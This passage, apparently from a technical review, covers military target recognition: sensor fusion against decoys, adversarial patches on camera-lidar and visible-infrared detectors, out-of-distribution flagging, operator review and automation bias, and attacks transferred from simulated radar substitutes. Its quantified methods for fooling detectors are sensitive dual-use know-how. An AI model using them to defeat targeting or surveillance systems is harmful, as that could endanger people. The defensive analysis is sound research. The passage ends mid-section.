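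None of these tests pairs radar with cameras against decoys, although radar is probably the most useful second sensor against fabric and plywood. Armed forces may have run such tests and kept the results secret. Field reports can't replace them, because they describe selected successes and rarely record how many decoys an army recognised and left alone. Russian troops have recently set out mannequins beside mock machine guns, apparently to distract Ukrainian drones that identify targets by machine vision, but UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says there is no reliable data on whether this works.

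### Timing, alignment, weather and weight

The arithmetic works only if all the readings come from the same object. Wang and colleagues had to convert the position of each detection from one camera's image to another's, and small errors could separate boxes only 30 pixels wide. Their program therefore enlarges small boxes by the largest expected error. Without this step, mAP fell from 82.7% to 26.0%. Although the program matches each box with at most one box from each camera, the enlarged boxes may sometimes cause it to match detections of two neighbouring vehicles, such as a decoy and a real tank parked side by side.

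The problem grows when the sensors sit on different platforms. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 8 kilometres in ten minutes, so a satellite radar image taken ten minutes earlier may show a different vehicle at the same spot. Suppose the radar reading belongs to the wrong object 30% of the time, and a wrong object gives a weak echo half the time. In the earlier example, the chance of a weak echo then rises from 4% to about 18% for a real vehicle and falls from 80% to about 71% for a decoy. The radar ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.25, and the suspect's chance of being real is 20%, not 5%.

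Bad weather can make a sensor useless. Cloud blocks a satellite's camera but not its radar, and fog and rain weaken infrared contrast. A blocked sensor should count as a ratio of 1. If a program records it as a "no" instead, bad weather has the same effect as an enemy suppressing that sensor. A system that requires all its sensors to agree will then find nothing. Wang and colleagues' program can work with two cameras, but they warn that cloud, fog, changing light and motion blur may reduce its accuracy, especially on faster aircraft.

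Computing power is less of an obstacle than the extra cameras, which add weight, draw power and need a clear view. The whole process took 16 milliseconds on a computer suitable for a drone, including a quarter of a millisecond to match the boxes and vote. An armed Gerbera costs about $10,000, which leaves little money for a second good sensor. In Ukraine both sides use cheap surveillance drones that send low-resolution video, partly because jamming limits the signal and air defenses threaten anything more expensive. A rough plywood copy may be enough to fool a single camera of that quality.

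One way around the weight limit is to leave the other sensors on the ground. Ukraine's Sky Fortress network tracks low-flying drones by their sound, using about 14,000 acoustic sensors according to NATO JALLC's *UAS acoustic sensor systems for artillery and drone threat detection* (2026). It can supply a second signature for a drone that appears on radar. It can't distinguish a plywood howitzer from a real one that isn't firing, because neither makes a sound.

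## Attacks on networks that learn to fuse sensors

Likelihood ratios and voting rules combine separate judgments from each sensor. A neural network can instead learn from labelled examples how to combine the sensors' data. Such networks usually find more objects than single-sensor ones, but an attacker can sometimes make the whole network fail by altering what one sensor records. Most of the evidence comes from self-driving cars, which combine cameras with radar or with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

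### Early, middle and late fusion

In early fusion, the network receives the sensors' raw data together, for example as a colour image with an extra layer that gives each pixel's distance. In middle fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features, which are numbers that describe edges, shapes or parts of objects. Another network then combines the features. In late fusion, separate networks do almost all the processing of each sensor's data, and a final step combines their results.

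Late fusion lets developers replace one sensor without retraining everything, but it makes less use of partial clues. A half-hidden tank may have a faint outline and a weak echo, neither strong enough to pass its own sensor's threshold. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* that most recent camera-radar models use middle fusion. But Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fusion is Not Enough* that two public driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, combined the sensors' results only at the end.

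### How one sensor comes to dominate

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, use a linear model to show how the imbalance can arise. Suppose a camera and a lidar both estimate a vehicle's length, and the network computes

output = g₁ × camera + g₂ × lidar, with g₁ + g₂ = 1.

If both sensors report 5 metres, the output is 5 metres for any weights g₁ and g₂ that sum to 1. Accuracy on unaltered training data therefore doesn't show that weights of 0.9 for the camera and 0.1 for the other sensor are riskier than equal ones. If an attacker adds 2 metres to the camera's estimate, the output rises by 1.8 metres with the unequal weights and by 1 metre with equal ones.

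In a larger network, each fused feature is a weighted sum of camera and lidar features, so a change Δ in one camera feature shifts every fused feature by Δ times the camera feature's weight in that sum. Cheng and colleagues point out that this happens even when the lidar data is untouched. Later layers receive only the fused features.

A car's radar returns far fewer points than a camera has pixels, so networks that fuse the two depend mainly on the camera, according to Zhou and colleagues. Many detectors first use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a vehicle, such a detector may also discard the vehicle's radar echo.

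### Attacks through a single sensor

Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-lidar detectors through the camera alone, with full knowledge of each network, using the public driving dataset nuScenes. Lidar is the more informative sensor in these detectors. BEVFusion-PKU, for example, has a published mean average precision of 67.9% with both sensors, 64.9% with lidar alone and 22.7% with the camera alone.

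A patch measuring 2 by 2.5 metres, digitally placed on the road in front of the car, nevertheless cut that detector's mAP from 82.4% to 35.3% in one street scene. A flat patch hardly changes the shape of the road, so a lidar-only detector would probably have been unaffected. Adding the camera had raised clean accuracy by three points on the larger test set, but it also exposed the detector to this attack.

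A second detector fell from 88.6% to 55.3%, while the other four lost less than one point. The two vulnerable detectors processed images with a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. Three of the other four used ResNet, an older design that works on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained one of the vulnerable detectors with ResNet, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

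Patches on a target vehicle worked against all six. The average confidence for the patched vehicle fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below the detection threshold of 0.3, and other objects were unaffected. The effect depended on size and distance. In simulation at 15 metres, a patch one metre square cut the confidence from 0.655 to 0.146, but a patch half a metre square cut it only to 0.626. The team also printed a road patch and photographed three pedestrians near it. The pedestrians' average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217, although this test paired the new photographs with old lidar data.

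Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models on nuScenes without using the networks' weights. Two of the models, CRN and RADIANT, detect objects. Heavy blur on the front camera's images cut the mAP of both by about a quarter, from 47.3% to 35.3% for CRN and from 36.3% to 27.2% for RADIANT. Stronger blur hardly lowered it further. The cars in nuScenes have six cameras and the researchers altered only the front one, so the blur may have wiped out nearly all detections in the front view while the other five cameras kept working. If so, the radar did almost nothing to make up for the loss.

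Tampering with the radar had much less effect. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's mAP from 57.5% to 55.9%, and adding false points equal to half the original number lowered it to 53.7%. The radar tests started from a higher clean score, so only the drops are comparable. The researchers did not optimize these changes to fool the network, so a more careful radar attack might do more damage. A detector that loses so little accuracy without most of its radar points gets little from the radar, and would be a poor choice for a force that adds radar to expose decoys.

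A network that fuses three inputs may fail when only one is attacked, even though the other two are intact. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on KITTI street scenes with three inputs: colour images, lidar depth and a depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. They attacked one input at a time with PGD, changing each value by at most 16/256. Average precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 14.3% when they attacked the colour image, and to below 4% when they attacked either depth input.

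Averaging the outputs of three separate networks was no better, because a single network's score can shift the average by any amount. If two networks each give "car" a score of 2 and an attacker lowers the third score to −10, the average is −2, although a simple vote would still favour "car" by two to one.

### Tests in which fusion helped

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) found that fusing camera and lidar data made detectors more robust. On unaltered data, the camera-lidar detector scored 0.361 with early fusion and 0.350 with late fusion, compared with 0.322 for the camera alone and 0.238 for lidar alone. When either sensor was attacked, the fused detectors held up better than a detector that used only that sensor. The gain was largest when the attacker could alter the whole image. In that case, early fusion was much more robust than the camera alone.

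Yang's team found no such advantage on KITTI, where their three-input detectors did not do significantly better than a one-input detector under the same attack. The size of the benefit appears to depend on the network and the attack. A force that already has a good sensor also needs to know whether the fused detector under attack does better than that sensor would have done alone, which neither comparison shows.

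Depth data may help because a printed pattern doesn't change an object's shape. *Talk Proposal* (Cornelius, Martin and colleagues, 2019) showed, in a driving simulator, that a standard detector could recognise a stop sign from the depth channel alone. An attacker would have to change the sign's shape as well as its colours to defeat both channels. The example is a demonstration without a measured success rate.

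### Patterns that work in visible light and infrared

Drones and border surveillance systems often pair a visible-light camera with an infrared one, and a single covering can alter both images. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports a universal patch, meaning one pattern for many scenes, that attacked detectors in both kinds of image. Its tests included DroneVehicle, a dataset of vehicles filmed from drones, which is closer to military use than street scenes are. *MEC-Patch* (2026) reports that a single patch deceived leading visible-infrared detectors and remained effective as environmental conditions changed.

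*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a different weakness. Fusion networks rely on an object appearing in the same place in both images, and most earlier patches did not disturb that alignment. The new attack shifts the infrared evidence so that the images no longer line up. Voting programs that match detections by position could have the same weakness.

Adding radar as a third sensor makes such an attack harder but not impossible. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that few examined fusion. They cite one in which specially made objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at once and got past the redundancy checks. They also simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals to create an object that wasn't there.

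### Training with one sensor corrupted

Developers can teach a network to cope with a bad sensor by corrupting one sensor's data during training. In every other training step, Kim and Ghosh added strong random noise first to the camera and then to the lidar, and adjusted the weights for whichever case gave the larger loss. They tested the detector on KITTI with noise in each sensor separately and recorded the lower of the two scores.

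For the cars that are easiest to see, this worst-case average precision rose from 47.4% to 71.7%, and clean average precision barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%. For cars of moderate difficulty, the worst case improved from 41.8% to 62.1%, but clean average precision fell from 72.7% to 67.1%. Adding noise to both sensors at once was less effective, reaching 61.5% on the easy cars, probably because the network was never trained to rely on an intact sensor.

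Random noise is much milder than a deliberate attack. When Yang's team adapted this method to their three-input detector and trained it on PGD attacks, its average precision under attack stayed below 10%, and its score on clean inputs fell to 71.4%.

### Checking for agreement before fusing

Yang and colleagues got much better results by adding a small network that compares the three sets of features and estimates which one, if any, is inconsistent with the others. The detector has four fusion modules, one that uses all three inputs and three that each leave out a different input. If the small network estimates a 95% probability that the colour image is the inconsistent input, the module without colour supplies 95% of the fused result.

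The team compared this with gated fusion, which learns how much weight to give each input. The table shows average precision for cars, with every attack designed against the defended network:

| Method | No attack | Colour attacked | Lidar attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Corrupted-sensor training | 71.4% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 9.4% |
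| Gated fusion, trained on attacks | 89.4% | 57.2% | 46.5% | 41.6% |
| Agreement check | 90.6% | 85.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% |

The agreement check lowered average precision on clean data by about three points and recovered most of the precision lost to the attacks. Training also took little compute, because the team froze the networks that process each sensor's data and trained only 3.3% of the weights against attacks.

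The check needs inputs that share information. On KITTI, the checking network gave the right answer for 96.2% of unaltered inputs. On kitchen videos, where the image, motion and sound have less in common, it was right only 66.8% of the time. The defended network recognised 17% to 22% of the actions in those videos under attack, compared with 31.4% when there was no attack. A photograph and a radar image of a tank also share limited information, so a military version might perform more as it did on the kitchen videos.

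The KITTI result also depends on the attacker altering only one input. Both the colour image and the stereo depth map come from cameras, so a painted pattern might corrupt both and make the lidar appear to be the faulty input. With only two sensors, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Cheng and colleagues raise this problem but do not solve it.

### Guarantees against one compromised sensor

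Two certified defenses for fused networks assume other limits on the attacker. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies camera-lidar detectors against physical changes such as rotation, and reports a 53.23% improvement in certified robustness to rotation over single-sensor models. It doesn't cover an enemy who controls what a sensor records. *MMCert* (2024) runs the network on many small random samples of each sensor's data and combines the answers, so a few altered pixels affect only some of the samples. In tests that included identifying the road in driving scenes, it gave better guarantees than an extension of an earlier single-input method. The guarantee fails if an attacker alters the whole camera image, because that affects every sample that includes camera data.

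A vote among three separate networks, one per sensor, provides a guarantee when at most one sensor is compromised. If all three answer "tank", at least two of those answers come from untouched sensors, so the vote would have been "tank" without the attack. If each network recognises 90% of real targets, as in the earlier voting example, the guarantee covers only the 72.9% that all three recognise. Separate networks also cannot combine faint clues from different sensors as a single network can.

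### When another sensor helps

Khan and his co-authors limited their review to road vehicles because drones often use different and simpler perception systems. Car sensors also sit on the same vehicle and detect nearby objects, while military sensors are often on separate platforms. The measured success rates therefore don't apply to military systems, but those systems probably share the weakness, because it arises when a network learns its weights from unaltered data, whatever sensors supply that data. An attacker also doesn't always need to know how a system fuses its sensors. Yang's team succeeded with attacks built on a network that used only one of the inputs.

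Adding a sensor is most likely to help when it measures something the enemy can't change with the same covering, such as radar alongside a camera, and when the network can still find targets after either sensor fails. Three sensors with overlapping information are better than two, because the system can identify the one that disagrees. A new sensor gives the enemy another way to attack when it is easier to deceive than the existing ones and the network weights it heavily without checking it.

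A force can test for this before it fields a system by attacking only the new sensor and comparing the fused detector's accuracy with that of the old sensor alone on the same scenes. If the fused detector does worse, the new sensor has made the system easier to deceive, and the force should add an agreement check or keep the sensors' networks separate.

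## Flagging suspicious inputs and handing them to a person

A system with several sensors can detect when one disagrees with the others. A drone with a single camera cannot make that comparison, so engineers use the network's own response to each image to score how closely the image resembles the training data. They flag the poorest matches as out-of-distribution, and the system usually refers these to a person.

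### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier gives each class a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The system flags the input if the highest probability is low. However, the classifier has to divide the 100% among the classes it was trained on, even when the image shows a combine harvester and those classes are all military vehicles. Softmax also uses only the differences between the raw scores and ignores how high they are.

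Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

energy = −log( e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ )

An image's energy is −log(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ), where s₁ to sₙ are the classifier's raw scores and log is the natural logarithm. Familiar images tend to have lower energy. For example, a classifier trained to recognise tanks, trucks and missile launchers might give a real tank raw scores of 10, 4 and 2. The probability of "tank" is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁴ + e²) = 99.7%, and the energy is −10.0. If a combine harvester gets 6, 0 and −2, the differences between the scores are the same, so the probability of "tank" is again 99.7%. But each score is 4 lower, which raises the energy to −6.0, so a threshold of −8 would pass the tank and flag the harvester.

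Liu and colleagues show the same problem in a real pair of images. Their classifier's highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The usual test sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then counts how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, an average of 51% passed when the threshold used the highest probability and 33% when it used energy. After the researchers retrained the network to give high energy to a large, varied set of other images, 3.3% passed. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) also found that this kind of retraining worked best of six methods on photographs of plant diseases, a harder test than most.

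In another approach, a program stores the average features that the network computes for each class and how much they normally vary. It then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class average, giving more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) uses this method to spot unknown drones by their radio signals. Its limit for each known drone type is the average distance of that type's training signals from the class average, plus three standard deviations. If the average distance is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.5, the program treats anything beyond 14.5 as unknown.

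Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting weights and flag the images on which the networks disagree. If three of five networks classify an image as a tank and two classify it as a truck, only 60% agree, and a system that requires 80% agreement would flag the image. Five networks need five times as much computation as one.

### Results on radar and overhead images

Radar makes the task harder because the images are noisy and different vehicles can look alike. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained a small network on five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types and treated the other five as unknown. They measured how often a score ranked a random unknown vehicle as less familiar than a random known one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

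When the network was trained to recognise a self-propelled gun and four light armoured vehicles, the distance score reached 91%. The unknown vehicles in that test included two tanks and a bulldozer. When the researchers swapped the known and unknown vehicles, the score fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. A version that compared the features of pairs of images reached only 63% after the swap. An armed force can't choose which unknown vehicles the enemy will bring, so it can't count on the better result.

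Lee and Kim also had trouble with the threshold, which they set at the largest distance that any training image had reached. With all the training images of the five known vehicles, the ranking was correct 93% of the time, yet the system accepted 91% of unknown vehicles as known. With a tenth of the images, the ranking was still correct 85% of the time, but the system rejected every unknown vehicle and recognised only 2% of the known ones. A good ranking is therefore of little use without a sensible threshold, and setting one properly takes examples of unknown vehicles, which a force may not have.

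A score might still be worth having if it picked out the images that the network gets wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this for US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy noise added. A program flagged any new image that lay farther from its nearest training image than 99% of the training images lay from theirs. It flagged every image of pure noise and every photograph of a household object. The results on radar images of vehicles were less clear. This table shows one of the four networks they examined closely:

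| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without added noise | 66% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Real, from a similar angle | 30% | 52.2% | 76.3% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 88% | 25.0% | 35.7% |

The network classified nearly all of the simulated images correctly, so most of those flags were needless. On the 1,345 real images from a similar angle, the flags were somewhat informative, as all four networks were less accurate on flagged images. But if this network had refused to label its 406 flagged images, it would have avoided 194 wrong answers and lost 212 right ones. Another 223 wrong answers had no flag. On images from the steeper angle, the network that flagged the most (96%) was also the most accurate, at 81%. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the score is a poor guide to whether a network can do its job.

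Training on unfamiliar examples helps with radar images, as it does with photographs. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (2021), Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues added a large, varied set of unlabelled radar images to the training data, altered them to fool the network, and trained it to spread its probability evenly over all classes when given them. They report that this nearly doubled the detection of unknown targets in key settings. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment* (2022), Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues updated networks with images collected where the system was operating. Tens or hundreds of samples greatly improved detection of the hardest unknown objects, in both satellite photographs and radar images, though the results depended heavily on the rules for adding and removing samples. A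 unit could use this method to teach a system about local farm machinery, but a new kind of decoy would enter the collection only after somebody had recognised one.

Evidence from overhead photographs is harder to judge. *RS-OOD* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods and tests designed for ordinary photographs suit overhead imagery poorly, partly because labelled data is scarce and each scene contains objects of very different sizes. *OpenEarthSensing* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the older overhead datasets are too easy, since most recent methods score highly on them. Its replacement dataset has 94 known categories and 95 unknown ones, including 47 chosen for their similarity to known ones.

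### Why deception can look ordinary

A familiarity score measures how closely an input resembles the training data, so it can flag harmless inputs and miss deceptive ones. It may flag a tractor in the snow just because the scene is unfamiliar. A bomber covered in tires is probably unfamiliar too, and there a flag would help because the tires are there to deceive. An inflatable tank that looks exactly like a real one to the camera will seem entirely familiar, and no score calculated from that image can expose it.

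A score also handles good imitations worse than other unfamiliar objects. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested a classifier on bird species that it had not learned. The classifier accepted 16% of the unknown birds as known species, and 44% of the unknown birds to which it gave a probability of at least 90%. Decoy makers aim for that kind of resemblance, and they also put their decoys in realistic places. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that these methods struggle when an unfamiliar object appears against a familiar background, as a plywood howitzer does in a treeline where a real one might be.

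An optimized pattern can even make an image look more familiar to the system than the unaltered original. Suppose an enemy paints a pattern on the tank in the earlier example, and the raw scores change from 10, 4 and 2 to 4, 12 and 2. The classifier now answers "truck" with a probability of 99.9%. The energy has fallen from −10 to −12, so the system would rate the wrong answer as more reliable than the right one. An attacker who knows about the detection score can also target it directly. In *RODEO* (2025), such an attack cut one outlier detector's result from 93.1 to zero.

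Most of these scores apply to objects the detector has already found, so if a patch makes the detector miss a truck, there is nothing to flag. A force would need a separate check on the whole scene, such as comparing it with yesterday's image.

### Few alerts are real

Suppose a surveillance system reports 10,000 detections a day, of which 10 are deceptive. Its flagging program catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

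- real alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500
- share of alerts that are real: 9 / 509 ≈ 1.8%

These assumptions are generous. The standard research test allows a 5% false-alarm rate, and at that setting the energy score caught only about two-thirds of unfamiliar photographs, most of which were nothing like the familiar ones. At two minutes per alert, a person would need about 17 hours to review 509 alerts a day.

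Improving the catch rate barely helps, because fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real even if the program caught all 10 deceptive objects. For half the alerts to be real, the program would have to flag no more than 9 of the 9,990 non-deceptive detections, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. The proportion of real alerts rises when the enemy uses deception more often. With 1,000 deceptive objects among the 10,000 detections, there would be 900 real alerts and 450 false ones, so two-thirds would be real. Flagging is therefore more useful on a front crowded with poor decoys than against a few carefully disguised objects.

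### Choosing what to do after a flag

The system can **reject the input**, which means labeling the object "unknown" and taking no further action. A simple rule for when to reject an input or ask a person is to compare how bad a wrong label would be with the burden of a person's check. If a wrong label is 20 times as bad, the system should ask whenever the chance of a wrong label is above 5%. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) supports such decisions by scoring how identifiable each target is. The rule works only if the estimated chance of error is accurate, and attackers often try to make a wrong answer look certain.

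**Look again or ask another sensor.** A drone can sometimes move to a better angle, but this takes time and exposes it to more risk. Another sensor can remove many false alarms with little effort if its errors are independent of the first check's. Suppose an infrared check also catches 90% of deceptive objects and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and the system keeps only the alerts that both checks raise. The 509 alerts shrink to about 33, of which only 8 involve real deception, but the two-minute checks now take about an hour a day instead of 17. The system also misses one more deceptive object, and a decoy with a heater inside may pass the infrared check too.

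DARPA's RACER program developed software that drives off-road vehicles without GPS. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, the software adjusts the vehicle's speed and path when conditions look unusual. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares this caution to that of a driver who eases off the accelerator after seeing an awkwardly parked car and a cluster of orange cones. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy in a US Army exercise sent RACER vehicles on long reconnaissance trips.

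RACER shows that graded caution can work in a moving vehicle, though neither account includes how often the vehicles slowed down unnecessarily. The software responds to confusing terrain, which is different from responding to deception. An enemy who learned what makes the vehicles slow down could put such objects along a track and wait there. DARPA says its developers can retrain a model for new terrain in a day instead of weeks, which should reduce needless warnings.

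A truck can safely slow down, but a missile in its final seconds can't slow down at all. Holding fire is usually safe for an attack drone, since the worst result is a missed target, but it can be the most dangerous choice for an air-defense battery facing what may be an incoming missile.

The machine passes every input it can't settle to a person, so the value of the arrangement depends on whether that person can judge those inputs better than the machine can.

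### Time and what the operator can see

If ten alerts arrive together and an operator takes two minutes to check each, the operator finishes the last one after 20 minutes. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 60 kilometres in that time.

Even with good information, people under pressure can get a simple fact wrong. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Its computer system recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but several of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The navy's investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

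Human review helps most when the person can see something the machine can't use. Handing inputs to a person therefore works well against adversarial patterns in camera images, but less well against reflectors in radar images. A reviewer needs other evidence to expose a good decoy, such as earlier images of the site or a report from a nearby unit. If the interface shows only the cropped image and the machine's label, the reviewer has no good grounds to disagree.

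### Over-trust and alert fatigue

People who work with a reliable automated aid tend to stop checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained operators may do better, but the experiment suggests that with any flagging system, a person may treat every detection without a flag as safe.

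In a task closer to military work, Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to a new system could therefore leave operators more likely to over-trust it than no introduction at all.

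False alerts cause the opposite problem. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures similar to baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. In the example above, 1.8% of the alerts are real. If operators missed 30% of the real ones, they would find about 6 of the 10 deceptive objects after 17 hours of work.

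### Lost links and deliberate alarms

A remote operator needs a working connection, and an enemy can jam it. The system then follows whatever rule its designers set for lost contact. If an attack drone holds fire whenever it can't reach its operator, an enemy can protect any flagged target with a jammer. If the drone attacks anyway, it does so without the human review that the flag was meant to trigger.

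People don't always follow written rules. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defense unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed all 176 people on board. Iran's civil aviation authority found that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so the direction it displayed was wrong by more than 100 degrees and the departing airliner appeared to be approaching. The operator reported the target, but his message didn't reach the command centre. The rules barred him from firing without approval, but he launched two missiles.

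The enemy can also set off alerts on purpose. If he scatters 500 cheap, odd-looking objects across the area and the system flags them all, the operators will have 1,009 alerts, and the share that leads to one of the 9 carefully disguised objects will fall from 1.8% to 0.9%. They will probably raise the threshold, which lets more of the disguised objects through. Operators can guard against this by ranking alerts by how much harm a mistake would do, so that an odd object in an empty field is reviewed after a doubtful target next to a village. They can also check a small random sample of the unflagged detections to estimate how much the system is missing, whatever the enemy does to the queue.

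Planting known fakes among the alerts would help keep operators attentive. If a unit added 50 test images of decoys to the 509 alerts, about one alert in ten would be real or planted. Volunteers in the baggage experiment missed 16% of targets when targets were that common. The extra checks would take operators another 100 minutes a day, but the unit would also learn how many decoys each operator misses.

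## Using several or changing models against transferred attacks

An enemy can build an attack against a substitute model and then use it on the real one. Engineers try to stop these transfer attacks by having several models vote, or by changing the model so that existing attacks stop working. Both defenses work only if the models have different weaknesses, and models built for the same job tend to share many of them.

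### Why attacks transfer

The linear classifier described earlier shows how an attack can carry over. An attacker who knew its weights could lower a tank's score of 2 by 3. Suppose the attacker has only a substitute, whose weights have the same size but not always the same sign. Wherever the signs agree, the attack lowers the real model's score, and wherever they differ, it raises it. If the signs agree on a share p of the pixels, the total loss is

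3 × (2p − 1).

If the models are unrelated, the signs agree on about half the pixels and the loss is about zero. At 90% agreement the loss is 2.4, which is enough to hide the tank. At 75% it is only 1.5, but doubling epsilon doubles it to 3. The attacker can therefore make up for a poor substitute with a more visible change.

In a neural network the gradient takes the place of the weights, so an attack transfers best when the two networks' gradients point in similar directions. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists this among several proposed causes of transfer. Another is that networks learn fragile clues from the data that people don't perceive. Training data can also lead separate networks to arrange features internally in the same way. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), 98% of attacks transferred between networks when correlations spanned all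 the features in the data, 33% when the features were correlated in pairs, and 5% when they were uncorrelated.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much each kind of similarity matters. They trained 60 detectors of fake face images, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Pretraining is initial training on a large general dataset, and many developers download networks that have already had it. They attacked each detector with a budget of 8/255 and tested the altered images on the other 59. One attack was AutoAttack, and the other searched for changes that work on average when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled. The table shows how many percentage points each similarity added to the success rate.

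| What the substitute and the target shared | AutoAttack | Averaged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Attacks made with a single substitute model succeeded on average 7% of the time with AutoAttack and 20% with the averaged attack. But at least one attack from the whole pool worked on 64% of the images, even when Mamede and colleagues excluded substitutes with the target's design or its full training set. An attacker could reach that rate only by finding out which attack works on each image.

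An attacker can build one attack against several substitute models at once without feedback from the target model. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a test on medical images, attacks built on one network succeeded against unseen networks about 81% of the time, and attacks built on several succeeded 92% of the time.

### A radar attack built on simulated images

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, studied how well attacks transfer when the enemy has none of the defender's radar images. The enemy knows the shape of its own tanks and can simulate how they look on radar. It can estimate the radar's frequency and resolution from intercepted signals, and a satellite's viewing angle from its orbit.

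The team used a public collection from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that pairs each of 1,345 real radar images, covering ten vehicle types, with a simulated image of the same vehicle. They trained eleven target networks on the real images and a substitute on the simulated ones, then attacked with a budget of 16/255. For comparison, they trained a second substitute on the real images. The table shows the average success rate against the targets.

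| Substitute trained on | PGD | Attack designed to tolerate shifts in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Simulated images | 25.0% | 42.5% |
| Simulated images, then improved for transfer | 47.4% | 56.2% |

Hiding the real images roughly halved the attacker's success, but improving the substitute recovered much of the loss. The improvement used no real images and came mainly from making the substitute's gradients steadier when its input was noisy. The improved substitute was worse at recognising real vehicles, at 47% instead of 66%, so an enemy doesn't need a good recognition model to build a good attack. Random noise of the same strength almost never fooled the targets.

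An enemy can't easily change individual radar pixels, so Peng and colleagues also tried three simulated scatterers. In a test on only 100 images, these fooled four target networks 26% of the time on average, and 35% with the improved substitute. In the team's 2022 study, which used a different dataset and gave the attacker full access to the network, three scatterers fooled it 87% of the time.

The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because each simulated image matched a real one in vehicle and viewing angle. Because the dataset was small, the team also had to train the target networks on the same real images it later attacked, so the rates may differ on new images.

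Newer studies have measured higher transfer rates, but for attackers with more knowledge. Lemeire and colleagues built reflector arrangements against AConvNet and tried them on four other networks trained on the same MSTAR images. The arrangements fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet. Attacks built on other networks were less effective when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), on cognitive radars, which adapt their operation to what they sense, reports transfer rates of 77% and 71% in tests across nine models.

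### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three models vote and an attack fools each with probability q. If they fail independently, the attack fools at least two of them with probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³.

At q = 40%, this is 0.288 + 0.064 = 35.2%. The middle column below assumes that half of all attacks fool either all three models or none, and that the other half succeed or fail on each model independently.

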